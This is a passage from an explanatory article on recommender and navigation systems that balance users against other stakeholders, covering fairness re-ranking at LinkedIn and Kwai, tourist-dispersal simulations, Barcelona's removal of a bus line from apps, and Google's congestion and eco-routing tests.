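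In 2018 LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks on a random half of its Recruiter users, with hundreds of thousands of people in the experiment. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the top 100, the worse-represented gender's representation rose on average from about 77 percent of its due share to about 99 percent. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all Recruiter users.

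That result is eight years old, and a more recent outside audit is less encouraging. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) covers 78 queries, run between December 2024 and May 2025, and about 26,000 candidates. Where the auditors could see most of the candidate pool, women were under-represented in the first 25 places in nearly every search. This gap remained after the auditors allowed for rounding. It had almost disappeared by rank 75 to 100, but many recruiters never read that far. When the auditors repeated a search on later days, women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 about 7 percentage points more often than men.

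Behzad and colleagues used a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates, and they inferred gender from first names. They think LinkedIn probably still applies some correction, since the gap shrinks further down the list. The audit can't show why the correction is weaker at the top, but it shows the danger of citing a company's launch figures to describe its product years later.

### Reserving space for newcomers

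*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a quota tried on Kwai, a short-video app run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. The system searched for the best 200 users for each new video, rather than the best videos for each user, and 2 percent of all showings were reserved for these matches. It gave more weight to expected likes and comments than to watch time, because creators can see likes and comments and post more when they get them.

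Chen and colleagues split both users and creators into two groups and showed each group of users only its own creators. An ordinary A/B test, which splits only users, would have failed because both groups would draw on the same creators, and a video promoted in one group would turn up in the other. After 21 days, 2.9 percent more creators posted on a given day than in the comparison group, where new videos already got some extra help.

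The authors state that user satisfaction, measured by daily users and watch time, did not fall, but they don't publish the figures. The small quota limits the possible damage in any case. How a system spreads the newcomers among users also matters. Without a cap, the matching assigned more than 10,000 videos to some users, so Chen and colleagues limited it to ten per user.

Newcomers can sometimes gain attention without a quota. In February 2025, a music service with tens of millions of daily listeners tested a model that also learned from the songs' content (*Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation*, 2025). The chance that people played a song to the end rose by 0.95 percent overall and by 2.2 percent for tracks less than a month old. The model had no fairness goal, but the added information helped it assess songs before many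 people had heard them.

### When fairness is cheap

Papers in this field often report that fairness makes recommendations only slightly worse for users. *TFROM* (2021), a method that balances fairness to customers and providers, lost "only a little recommendation quality" on three real datasets. These losses are only predicted, but the claim is plausible when many items are nearly equally good.

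In Singh and Joachims's example of six applicants, the strictest group rule gives men and women equal average exposure, regardless of relevance. It lowered the employers' utility from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4 percent. They then imagined men with relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and women with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule produces the same mixture of rankings as before, but utility falls by about 21 percent. The merit rule would entitle the women to only about 2 percent of the exposure, so it would not require this equal split. But it could not be satisfied either, because even the bottom three places receive 36 percent.

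LinkedIn's live test is the best evidence that fairness can involve little loss in practice, and it fits this pattern. The re-ranker only reordered people who already met the recruiter's criteria, often a large pool. The result might have been different in a narrow search with five qualified candidates. The test also measured messages, an early step in hiring, rather than who got the jobs or how well they did.

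The loss also falls more heavily on some users than others. In the FairRec example, the average traveller loses 12 percent, but Ana accounts for most of that loss. More varied tastes would lower the total loss, as they did among the preprint readers Greenwood and colleagues studied.

### Who decides what a provider deserves

Proportional exposure treats the relevance score as a measure of what each provider deserves, but the score may contain the bias the rule is meant to correct. Biswas and colleagues object that if popularity has inflated some scores, exposure in proportion to them will reproduce much the same inequality. Singh and Joachims concede in a footnote that the men's advantage of 0.03 might come from 3 percent of employers being biased. If so, their rule would still leave the women with about 4 percent less exposure because of that bias, down from 45 percent less.

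For newcomers, a platform can partly answer this objection by collecting better evidence. In Kwai's test, the first version of the new system raised the number of new videos that reached 1,000 showings by 11.7 percent. It showed each video to only 200 users, so the ordinary recommender must have supplied the remaining showings after learning from those users' reactions. The old scores had evidently underrated some of these videos. This kind of repair gets harder with delay: in simulations from *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025), a fairness measure for creators kept users satisfied and worked well on a young platform, but it was less effective the more bias had already built up.

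Collecting more clicks won't fix the scores if the people clicking are prejudiced, or if the candidates had unequal chances long before they joined the site. Correcting the scores then requires a view of what they would have been in a fairer world, and people can reasonably disagree about that. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, lists several value judgements built into such methods, including the idea that items should get the exposure they "deserve".

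LinkedIn's target was the gender mix of the people who matched the search. If women list fewer of their skills, however, the search will miss some qualified women and the target will be too low. Using the mix of all members would avoid this but ignore qualifications. FairRec needs no measure of providers' merit, but it guarantees a damp flat the same minimum exposure as a good one. Biswas and colleagues let a platform set a higher minimum for higher-rated providers, but this makes exposure depend on ratings again, including any bias in them.

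## Spreading tourists away from crowded places

Small hosts and new artists want more attention than a ranking gives them, but a famous sight can attract too many visitors. Tourists come to Barcelona to see Gaudí's Park Güell, and the people who live beside it put up with full buses and constant taxi traffic. Many residents would gain if recommenders sent some tourists elsewhere, but most of the tourists would rather see the park.

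But crowds also spoil the visit, so the two groups' interests conflict less than they seem to. Merinov and Ricci (2025), in *Simulating the Impact of Recommendation Salience on Tourists Experienced Utility*, observe that visitors to popular sights lose time in queues and cramped spaces, and often enjoy the visit less than they expected. Ricci (2026) writes in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Multiple Stakeholders* that tourists tend to underestimate this and go to places they know are overcrowded. A recommender trained on past visits learns where people chose to go, which may not be the places they enjoyed.

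Such a recommender can also gather people in one spot. Ricci (2025), in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good*, gives an example from visit records in Verona, where most systems would send all the tourists at a particular sight to the same next sight on a sunny day, and all of them to another on a rainy day.

### A tourist who knows part of the city

Most visitors know only a small part of a city, so steering them away from crowded sights can improve their choices. If they knew every sight and always picked their favourites, steering them elsewhere could only make their choices worse. But somebody who loves Roman mosaics may never have heard of a quiet museum full of them, and recommending it would help both the visitor and the residents around the Colosseum. This would be a *positive-sum result*, meaning it is better for both sides than no recommendation.

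Merinov and Ricci (2024), in *Positive-Sum Impact of Multistakeholder Recommender Systems for Urban Tourism Promotion*, tested the idea with simulations based on visit records from three cities. The cities were Rome, Florence and Istanbul, according to Ricci, who also describes a longer version of the study that appeared in the journal *Applied Soft Computing* in 2026. The simulation has five steps:

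1. The system learns a few places that a tourist has visited before, for example three, and uses them to predict how much the tourist would like every other place.
2. It ranks places by the weighted sum of the tourist's utility and a societal value, which is positive for places that aren't overcrowded and zero for the rest. It recommends the top few.
3. The simulated tourist considers the recommended places and the ones they already knew.
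4. The tourist chooses places to visit from this set, and is more likely to choose those with higher utility.
5. The researchers compare these visits with the ones the same tourists would have made without any recommendations. The change in the tourists' utility is the *user uplift*, and the change in the city's is the *destination uplift*.

Step 4 uses a formula called softmax. The probability that a tourist picks place k is

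P(k) = exp(β·u_k) / Σ exp(β·u_j)

where u_k is the utility of place k and the sum covers every place j that the tourist is aware of. The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. At zero the tourist picks at random, and at a very high value the tourist nearly always picks the best place. Merinov and Ricci calibrated the model on the visit records, so that simulated tourists got about as much utility from their choices as the real ones had.

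For example, suppose β is 1 and a tourist knows only two sights, A with a utility of 2 and B with a utility of 1, both of them crowded. The app can recommend one place:

| Recommended place | Chance that the tourist goes somewhere quiet | Tourist's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.73 |
| Sight A, which the tourist already knows | 0% | 1.73 |
| An unknown quiet place with a utility of 2 | 42% | 1.84 |
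| An unknown quiet place with a utility of 0 | 9% | 1.58 |

Recommending the well-chosen quiet place helps everybody, while recommending the badly chosen one attracts few visitors and disappoints those who go. Recommending A changes nothing, because in this model a recommendation only makes a place known, not more attractive.

### The weights that help both sides

These cases help explain why the trade-off weight λ matters. A very low λ fills the list with popular sights that many tourists already know, while a very high λ fills it with quiet places that the system chose with little regard for the tourist's taste. Merinov and Ricci found that promoting unpopular sights too little or too much can be bad for both the tourists and the city, and that a range of weights in between benefits both.

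In Rome, with three known visits per tourist and the most accurate prediction method tested, this range ended at a λ of 0.38. At that point the average tourist was as well off as without recommendations, and visits to the less crowded places rose by 7 percent. At the other end of the range, where the city only broke even, the tourists' average uplift was also about 0.07. The corresponding gains were 0.02 and 0.03 in Florence and 0.04 and 0.07 in Istanbul.

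An operator who chooses a weight within this range divides a gain between tourists and residents. At 0.38, residents get all of it. Some tourists may be worse off at that weight, which is easy to overlook because the average tourist loses nothing.

The system needed little information about each tourist. In Rome, a version that predicted taste only from each place's overall popularity did about as well as the version that used three known visits per tourist, and using a tourist's full history raised the average gains only from 0.07 to 0.09. A city could therefore try a simple list of this kind without collecting data on its visitors.

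### Why the busiest sights stay busy

The 7 percent is a total for all the less crowded places. Visits to most of the popular central sights in Rome fell, but visits to a few rose. Ricci explains that the top sights are well known and much liked, and that the city has no less crowded place that tourists would like more. The formula can also keep a crowded sight on the list if its predicted utility outweighs the bonus for quiet places, and a tourist who had never heard of the sight may then go.

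A policy against overtourism may therefore give the least relief to the residents with the most reason to complain. A city that tries such a system should count visitors at each major sight, since crowding could get worse at the Trevi Fountain even if the overall figure is good.

Ricci suggests that a recommender could reduce visits to the most popular sights by lowering tourists' expectations of them, which he calls persuasion. For instance, an app might show the length of the queue. If the queue is real, tourists would probably want to know about it. But the system would be trying to change how tourists feel about a place they already know, which goes further than telling them about a new one.

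### Making a quiet place stand out

In a small city, tourists may already know all the sights, so a recommender system can only make some of them more attractive. Merinov and Ricci studied this in Verona by simulating the *salience* of a recommendation, meaning how strongly it makes a place stand out when the tourist is deciding. In their model, a sight's appeal depends on its popularity, topic and distance, and a recommendation temporarily raises the popularity part. They then calculated how much tourists enjoyed the visit itself, with a penalty for crowding.

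A longer study, which Ricci also presents, compares three recommenders in Verona and Brixen, a small town in the Italian Alps. One recommended sights at random, one favoured popular sights and one favoured less crowded ones. In one simulated visit to Verona, a tourist who had seen the Arena and the cathedral would have gone on to Juliet's house, but the crowd-aware recommender sent them to the church of Santa Anastasia.

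In Verona, the crowd-aware recommender reduced the harm that crowding did to the visit, especially when its recommendations were more salient, but the popularity-based recommender did not. In Brixen, neither recommender reduced that harm noticeably, however salient its recommendations were, so a good result in one city is only weak evidence that a recommender will work in another.

In both places, both of these recommenders raised the tourists' utility before the crowding penalty. Part of this gain comes from the model's use of softmax, which makes simulated tourists sometimes choose a less suitable sight, so any push towards better-rated sights corrects an error. But skipping a highly rated church may not be an error for a real tourist, who may have a good reason that the model doesn't include, such as a tired child.

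Ricci compares simulated tourists to crash-test dummies, which let engineers test a car before people drive it. He says that simulation does not replace studies with real users, and that it is hard to find out what tourists know about a city. The positive-sum result depends on what they know. If tourists already know more of the quiet places than the simulation assumes, they learn less from the recommendations and the gains shrink.

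The available data are also old. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026) review travel recommenders in *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*. They report that the field's public data sets record visits from more than ten years ago, and that they know of no new ones since the pandemic. Some of the places in the existing data sets have closed.

### A harm score for city trips

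The simulations use a very simple measure of societal value, in which a place is either overcrowded or not. A group at the Technical University of Munich built a more detailed one for choosing between cities. *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* covers 200 European cities and gives each a score that depends on where the traveller starts and in which month:

SFI = α·emissions + β·popularity + Γ·seasonality

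SFI stands for Societal Fairness Indicator, and a lower score is supposed to mean less harm to residents and the environment. The final weights are 0.281, 0.334 and 0.385. Each of the three parts is itself a weighted sum, however, and multiplying the weights shows how much each ingredient counts:

| Ingredient that raises a city's harm score | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Uneven Airbnb prices within the month | 21% |
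| Uneven visitor arrivals over the year | 17% |
| Number of attractions | 16% |
| Cost of the journey | 12% |
| Number of Tripadvisor reviews and opinions | 11% |
| Duration of the journey | 10% |
| Google image searches for the city | 7% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions of the journey | 6% |

Emissions account for only 6 percent because the "emissions" part of the formula also includes the journey's cost and duration, and cost counts twice as much as emissions. If two trips pollute equally, the one with the more expensive ticket gets the worse score, although a higher ticket price does no obvious harm to anyone but the traveller.

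The weights come from a survey of 200 Europeans who had listed travel as a hobby. They rated how much various factors mattered when they chose a trip, including a lower carbon footprint, a less famous city and avoiding the busiest time of year, on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"). The researchers averaged and rescaled the answers, and the published weights add up to 1 within each part of the formula, apart from rounding.

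This method measures what travellers care about, not how much harm a trip does. If travellers lost interest in the climate, the weight on emissions would fall, even though a flight would do as much damage as before. Travellers also said that the number of sights in a city mattered a lot to them, evidently because they like sights, so that number got a large weight. But the index counts sights against a city, so the more travellers want to see them, the more it penalises cities that have them.

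The seasonality part of the index has a similar problem. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is low when visitors or prices are spread evenly, so a city that is crowded all year gets a good score. By the paper's figures, Barcelona's seasonality is about 0.055 in July and 0.111 in February. Airbnb prices there vary less within July than within any other month, so a traveller who follows this part of the index would visit Barcelona in July, even though the paper notes that tourism usually peaks in summer.

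The paper justifies the index by citing the problems tourism causes residents, such as higher housing costs and heavier traffic. But the survey addressed its participants only as travellers, and none of the index's components measures rents, noise or how residents feel. A resident of Barcelona might have ranked the components very differently or asked for other ones.

### Why people said they would take the train

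Designers of such systems often hope that people will give up some utility for the sake of sustainability, but the Munich survey offers little evidence that they will. It showed participants seven trips between cities, with the time, cost and emissions of going by train, car or plane, and asked how they would travel and why. Trains were popular for several of the trips, but only about 16 percent of the reasons for taking them concerned the lowest emissions, while 47 percent concerned convenience and most of the rest concerned price. People who chose to fly mostly did so for speed.

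Even the 16 percent may have given up very little, because the train could have been quick and cheap on those routes too. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody actually had to spend an extra five hours on a train. These answers fit the idea of sacrifice less well than the positive-sum idea that people readily accept the greener option when it also suits them.

In a second survey, the group showed another 200 Europeans a mock-up of an app that ranked trips from Munich in July by the index. The paper reports that 84 percent were neutral or agreed that cities with a lower score were more appealing, but this figure counts neutral answers as support. Thirty percent agreed that the score was helpful, and 32 percent disagreed.

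### The bus that disappeared from the map

Barcelona steered tourists away from bus 116 without a formula, by having it removed from navigation apps in 2024. Daily ridership then fell by more than a third. The 116 is a minibus for 20 to 25 people that serves the narrow streets around Park Güell. La Voz de Lanzarote's *The bus that was saved from tourist massification* (2024) reported that tourists filled it from the first stop, although they had many other ways to reach the park by public transport. Luz López, a 75-year-old resident, said that people with walking sticks had been unable to get on.

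César Sánchez, an activist who had lobbied the council about the problem for eight years, said residents had laughed at the idea at first but were amazed by how well it worked.

The council took some time to acknowledge the measure openly. Hughes's Euronews article *'We need to eliminate references to it online'* reports that the deputy mayor, Albert Batlle, while still declining to confirm the council's role, said that online references to the bus had to go. Google said that routes disappear only at the council's request, but did not say outright that the council had made one in this case. Councillor Laia Bonet then defended the removal at a press conference in April. The council's formal plan gives the removal's purpose as reducing the 3,000 daily trips, and Barcelona City Council's *New measures to improve mobility in the area around Park Güell* gives it as preventing overcrowding.

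Residents and newspaper readers could therefore find out what had happened, but a tourist looking for a route could not. The plan included no notice to visitors that the apps were leaving out a bus. The same package did include a campaign, "Sold out", to warn visitors that they could no longer buy park tickets at the gate. The council hid the bus and publicized the ticket change for the same reason, to keep tourists away. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on definitions that a later section compares.

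The removal very probably caused most of the fall in ridership, which was large and quick. The figures show less about who benefited, because they count tourists and residents together. The council had also put an extra vehicle on the line on Saturdays and public holidays, and on working days when necessary, which may account for some of the seats that residents regained.

The figures also don't show where more than a thousand daily passengers went. Most of the park's visitors already came by metro and walked the last stretch, so some of the bus passengers may have done the same. Others may have switched to the 24 or the V19, two larger bus lines that also had overcrowding alerts.

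The council later added up to eight buses to the V19 at weekends and on public holidays, starting on 12 April 2025, to reduce crowding. By early May, overcrowding alerts had fallen by 40 percent even though passengers had validated 25 percent more tickets, according to Barcelona City Council's *Extra buses on the V19 service reduce the build-up of passengers* (2025). These figures cover less than four weeks, and the council doesn't connect the extra passengers with the 116. But they suggest that a city willing to pay can relieve a crowded bus line openly. Removing a line from an app costs almost nothing, whereas the 2024 plan set aside 500,000 euros for strengthening the three lines.

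### Where the crowd goes next

Park Güell in Barcelona shows how easily crowding can move nearby when a city restricts access to one place. In 2013 the city began to limit entry to the part of the park with Gaudí's buildings. Barcelona City Council acknowledges that some visitors then gathered in the surrounding streets instead. The city later closed the streets near the main entrance to most traffic. Those streets became calmer, but taxis and hired cars collected just outside the closed area, around the Rambla de Mercedes, and circled there looking for passengers. In its plan, the council calls this an "externality" of the earlier measure. Its solution in 2024 was to extend the closed area and triple the size of a taxi rank on another road, the Carretera del Carmel.

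Each step helped one group of residents and sent part of the problem to another. Some of the steps may still have been worthwhile, because an extra visitor may do more harm in a place that is already crowded. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of visitors, so twice as many people do four times the harm. A famous plaza gets 1,000 visitors a day, a quiet one gets 100, and an app moves 100 people from the first to the second. Total harm falls by about 16 percent, but the people around the quiet plaza suffer four times as much.

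This calculation assumes that both squares can cope with the same number of people. If the quiet one has a single café and one narrow lane, it makes more sense to measure each crowd against what the place is used to. The famous square's crowd then falls from 1 to 0.9, and the quiet one's rises from 1 to 2. Squaring these numbers and adding them gives a total harm of 2 before the move and 4.81 after it. Whether dispersal helps depends on how many people the receiving places can take, which the weighted sum leaves out when it gives every uncrowded place the same bonus.

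The optimisation in Merinov and Ricci's study also treats the set of uncrowded places as fixed, so a quiet church in that set keeps its bonus however many people the system sends there. The same group's 2022 simulation of an Italian village reduced the bonus as each sight filled up. This better protects the places tourists are sent to, though somebody still has to decide when a place is full.

Dispersal also affects residents who have not agreed to it. The residents of the Rambla de Mercedes had not agreed to the taxis, and those beside the park had not agreed to the tourists. Researchers sometimes write as though receiving more visitors were only a benefit. The 2022 study by Merinov and colleagues aimed to protect popular destinations and "stimulate the development of less mature destinations" by spreading tourists out. *Towards Sustainable Recommendations in Urban Tourism* (Merinov, 2024)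 describes the goal as "more niche and urban-friendly" behaviour, but niche behaviour may not be urban-friendly.

Many quiet places would welcome visitors. *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* points out that too little tourism also does harm, as hotels and guides found during the pandemic. But low visitor numbers don't show whether a town's residents want more tourists. Planners would have to ask them, as participatory planning does. The later section on who may set the goals returns to this.

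### What has happened in real destinations

There is little field evidence. One of the larger recent efforts is TOURISMO, a European project with eight pilot sites around the Mediterranean, including Florence, Rhodes and two in Valencia. The sites installed people counters, cameras and other sensors, and showed local managers the data on dashboards. TOURISMO's *Impact Assessment of Pilot Results* (2026) reports that managers can now see when and where crowds form, which many of them previously had to estimate. It does not definitively measure the pilots' effect on the destinations, and says that the effect on local communities will need longer observation.

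A pilot at Golden Bay, a beach in Malta, offers visitors live information about how crowded it is. This is a more open way to steer people than Barcelona's, because visitors learn something true and can still decide to go. The assessment doesn't establish how many people stayed away or where they went instead, so this method could also move a crowd to the next beach.

Commercial platforms have done little to spread tourists out. Bellogín and colleagues write that even major travel platforms still advertise popular destinations and use quite simple methods to learn what people want. Most of the sophisticated recommenders in the research literature have never reached ordinary travellers.

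Chatbots may matter more, because travellers are rapidly turning to simple applications built on generative AI to begin planning, according to the same review. The travel industry is optimistic about this. In September 2026 Ethan Lin, a co-founder of the booking platform Klook, called overtourism "a concentration problem, not a volume problem" and said that AI helps to spread visitors to lesser-known destinations. His main evidence, reported in *AI solves overtourism’s ‘concentration problem’ by helping people find hidden gems* (Ang, 2026), was a Klook survey of young travellers in Asia, 57 percent of whom had used AI to find new destinations or experiences. David Mann, an economist at Mastercard, added that the company's data show people who pay for AI tools travelling to little-visited places more often than other people do.

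Both companies earn money when people travel, and neither finding shows that AI disperses crowds. A destination can be new to the traveller and still be crowded, as Kyoto would be for a first-time visitor who discovered it with a chatbot. People who pay for AI subscriptions may also be richer or more adventurous than others, and might have gone to remote places anyway. A convincing test would compare where otherwise similar travellers went with and without a chatbot's advice.

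There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. Ricci describes earlier simulations of online shopping in which systems that gave everybody the same recommendations concentrated choices on fewer items than personalised systems did. A chatbot that knows nothing about the person asking might well give thousands of people much the same list of places to visit in Rome. Even a list of "hidden gems" would then send them all to the same few places.

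A chatbot also has no obvious counterpart to λ that a city or an operator could adjust. In *Toward Agentic Reconciliation*, Banerjee, Satish and colleagues argue that a single language model is poorly suited to balancing the competing interests in tourism, and they favor negotiation among the stakeholders instead. Because it is a position paper, it can't show how often today's chatbots recommend the same crowded sights.

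## Steering for less traffic and lower emissions

A tourist whom an app steers away from a crowded square may have a better afternoon, but a driver who takes a detour to relieve a crowded road mostly helps other drivers. Every car on a busy road slows the cars around it, and drivers don't pay for the delay they cause, so they ignore it when choosing routes.

### Pigou's two roads

The English economist Arthur Pigou described this problem in 1920 using two roads between the same two places. In a version now common in textbooks, a country road always takes 60 minutes, however many people use it. A bridge takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone crosses it and 30 if half do.

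If nobody steers them, all drivers take the bridge, because it never takes longer than the country road and is faster as soon as one driver stays away. Everybody therefore needs 60 minutes, while the country road stands empty. This is called *selfish routing*, and it leads to the equilibrium that the transport researcher John Wardrop defined in 1952. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this equilibrium as a state in which no traveller can do better by changing only their own route.

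Now suppose an app sends some of the drivers along the country road. If x is the share who still take the bridge, the average journey in minutes is

60·(1 − x) + 60·x·x

| Share sent to the country road | Minutes by country road | Minutes by bridge | Average minutes | Minutes a diverted driver could save by disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 54.6 | 6 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 | 48.75 | 15 |
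| 50% | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 75% | 60 | 15 | 48.75 | 45 |

An even split gives the lowest average, 45 minutes. The diverted half still need 60 minutes, as before, and the other half need only 30, so nobody is worse off. But each diverted driver could halve their journey time by taking the bridge, and if they all do, everyone is back at 60 minutes.

The app could send each driver along the country road every other day, so that everyone averages 45 minutes. Even then, a driver who ignored the app and always took the bridge would average 30.

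Diverting a small share of drivers can achieve much of the benefit while giving those drivers little reason to disobey. Sending a tenth of the drivers along the country road achieves more than a third of the possible saving, and each of them could gain only six minutes by disobeying. Çolak, Lima and González found something similar in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016). They modelled central route planning that gave varying weight to the social good, and a moderate weight was enough to save a significant amount of time.

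### Disobedience and tolls

Planners can account for drivers who ignore recommendations. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from past trips how likely each driver is to follow a recommendation. It chooses the recommendations that should bring traffic on every road closest to the ideal pattern. In a simulation with 16 junctions, this reduced travel time compared with simpler strategies. But in a real city, such a system might learn to give detours to the drivers who reliably accept them, so the most cooperative drivers would lose the most time.

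A toll removes the temptation instead. Suppose all drivers value their time equally and the bridge toll equals what they would pay to save 30 minutes. With an even split, nobody has a reason to switch, because a 30-minute trip with the toll is exactly as bad as a 60-minute trip without it. The drivers are no better off than before, though, and the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll.

New York has charged cars $9 to enter its central business district during the day since January 2025. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compares the city with other large American cities using Google Maps data. Speeds in the zone rose by 11 percent. Speeds outside it also rose slightly, and because many more trips take place there, those gains made up most of the benefit to drivers.

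An app can change people's routes without them noticing, whereas drivers can see a toll and object to it. New York debated its toll for decades before introducing it.

### Google's test in ten cities

Google has tested this kind of steering on real drivers. The full paper appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, and Arora and Kreidieh published the company's account on 7 July. The test ran for six months, but the account doesn't give the dates.

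In each of the ten cities, the researchers chose about 100 stretches of road that were regularly congested. A navigation app gives each stretch a score, based mainly on travel time, and picks the route with the lowest total. The researchers raised the scores of the chosen stretches, so the app treated them as worse than they were. The app then chose an alternative if it took about as long and used similar types of road.

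For example, suppose the usual route takes 30 minutes and the app adds an imaginary two minutes for a congested stretch. The app then treats the route as taking 32 minutes, so it ranks a 31-minute alternative first but not a 33-minute one. The surcharge plays the same role as the trade-off weight λ in a ranking.

The researchers alternated between the new rule and the ordinary one across a whole city on consecutive days. Randomly rerouting half the drivers would not have worked, because the other half would also have benefited from the clearer roads. Kwai's researchers had to separate their groups of users and creators for much the same reason.

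*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends this *switchback* design for computer networks, which have the same difficulty, and explains its weaknesses. Other events may coincide with the treated days, and effects can carry over from one period to the next. For example, a driver who discovers a pleasant detour on Monday might take it again on Tuesday, when the app no longer suggests it, which would make the measured effect too small.

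Fewer than 2 percent of the observed trips got a different recommendation. The median effects, averaged across the cities, were as follows:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted stretches | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted stretches | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected stretches | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected stretches, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

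The affected stretches include the roads that received the diverted cars, so the diversion did more than move delay from one road to another. SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), reported that travel times fell by 0.7 percent. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways, and speeds there rose by about 4.6 percent.

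So few diversions can matter because delay grows very steeply on a full road. Traffic engineers often use this formula, which also appears in Bang and colleagues' model:

t = t₀·(1 + 0.15·(x/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, x is the number of cars per hour and c is the road's capacity. Suppose one road carries 1.5 times its capacity, and a longer road with the same capacity is half full. If 2 percent of the cars on the crowded road move to the longer one, travel time falls by about 3.4 percent on the crowded road and rises by about 0.2 percent on the longer one.

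The climate benefit was small for a city with millions of cars. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. SFGATE gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles, and Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, gives about 1,000 tons per city.

Larger diversions might not bring proportionally larger gains. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGATE that if rerouting works too well, "more people will start driving" and the congestion will return. Planners call this *induced demand*, and it also happens when they widen a road. Bayen said the team therefore "only operated at the margin", making improvements too small for people to notice and respond to.

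Roepel describes the test as a one-off. Bayen suggests that cities might use the findings on a larger scale, but Arora and Kreidieh write that no leading navigation product yet optimises routes for the whole network.

### The people on the detour

The city's average gain doesn't measure what the diverted drivers gave up. Google says their alternative routes had "similar travel times", but it doesn't define "similar" or report how long the diverted trips took.

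Diverted drivers probably lost little time. In Wardrop's equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take equally long, so the first few drivers to switch lose almost nothing. There were at least 49 unaltered trips for every altered one. If a diverted driver lost a minute and 49 others saved six seconds each, the others would together save almost five minutes for each minute lost. These times are invented, and Google could settle the question by publishing the real ones.

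Google declined to tell SFGATE whether it had informed drivers or the city authorities, and its published account mentions no notice to either. Roepel points out that people could still choose any route on the screen. That limits the harm, but drivers can't decide whether to take a detour for other people's sake if they don't know that is why the app favours it. A parent late for the school run, for example, might have refused a detour that other drivers might gladly have taken.

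Arora and Kreidieh also report good results for the roads that took the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, the cars that left the central highway spread over more roads, and each road got a small increase. Speeds there held steady and emissions stayed lower despite the extra cars. The preference for similar types of road should also have kept highway traffic off residential streets.

These measures, however, only cover effects on drivers. A street can become noisier or harder for a child to cross while traffic keeps moving, and Google's account doesn't report on noise or ease of crossing. Conditions can also get worse on some roads even when the average across all affected roads improves.

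Residents have long had trouble with ordinary navigation apps. The radio station KALW (2017) reported on efforts by Fremont, California, to stop apps from sending drivers down a restricted route. Waze updated its map quickly after the city told it about a new sign, but Google Maps took more than three months, although Google owned both.

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled the San Francisco Bay Area with every driver rerouting around traffic. About 7,000 kilometres of local roads carried more cars in the morning peak. Three quarters of that length gained fewer than six vehicles, but 110 kilometres became newly congested.

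Navigation apps can also concentrate traffic. In simulations of three cities, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) found that when many drivers follow an app, they use fewer different roads, which concentrates congestion and emissions on those roads. Google's test instead spread traffic out, so its detours are fairly compared with the traffic that apps already produce.

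### The fuel-efficient route

Google Maps' eco-friendly routing has a different goal, lower emissions, and also benefits the driver. Google says the app recommends the greener route unless that route takes much longer or saves very little fuel, in which case the app shows the difference and lets the driver choose. Drivers who always want the fastest route can turn off "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" in Settings under Navigation, or under Options once they have directions.

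The app estimates fuel use from the average consumption of vehicles in the region and the route's hills, road types and stop-and-go traffic. It relies on work by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and data from the European Environment Agency.

When Google brought the feature to Europe, *More ways to drive sustainably and save money with Google Maps* (Lozano-Aguilera, 2022) gave the example of a trip from Athlone to Limerick in Ireland. The greener route would take nine minutes longer and save nearly 30 percent of the fuel. Lozano-Aguilera presented this as saving the driver money as well as helping the climate.

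In this example, the driver's fuel savings are worth more than the cut in emissions. Suppose the trip would otherwise take 8 litres of petrol at €1.80 a litre. The greener route saves 2.4 litres, or about €4.30, so it suits anyone who values their time at less than about €29 an hour. Shi and colleagues use a value of $18 an hour for American drivers. Burning 2.4 litres releases about 5.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and even at €200 of damage per tonne, avoiding that is worth about €1.10 to the rest of the world.

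Many drivers would therefore choose the greener route out of self-interest if they knew about it. For them, the app is providing useful information, as it would by pointing out a cheaper petrol station. The app is more clearly steering for others' benefit when a driver has a company fuel card and loses nine minutes while the employer saves the money. The same is true when the greener route has a toll that exceeds the savings on fuel.

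France tried to require similar information by law. A decree of August 2022 required navigation apps to show each trip's environmental impact and to offer a motorway route at 20 km/h below the usual speed (Pujol, 2026, *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*). France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a French company that sells driving alerts.

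### Savings compared with what?

Lozano-Aguilera reported that by September 2022 the feature had helped avoid more than half a million metric tons of carbon emissions in the United States and Canada. The announcement doesn't give the baseline for this figure. According to Google's later environmental reports, the company takes the predicted fuel use on the fastest routes and subtracts the predicted use on the fuel-efficient routes that people chose instead.

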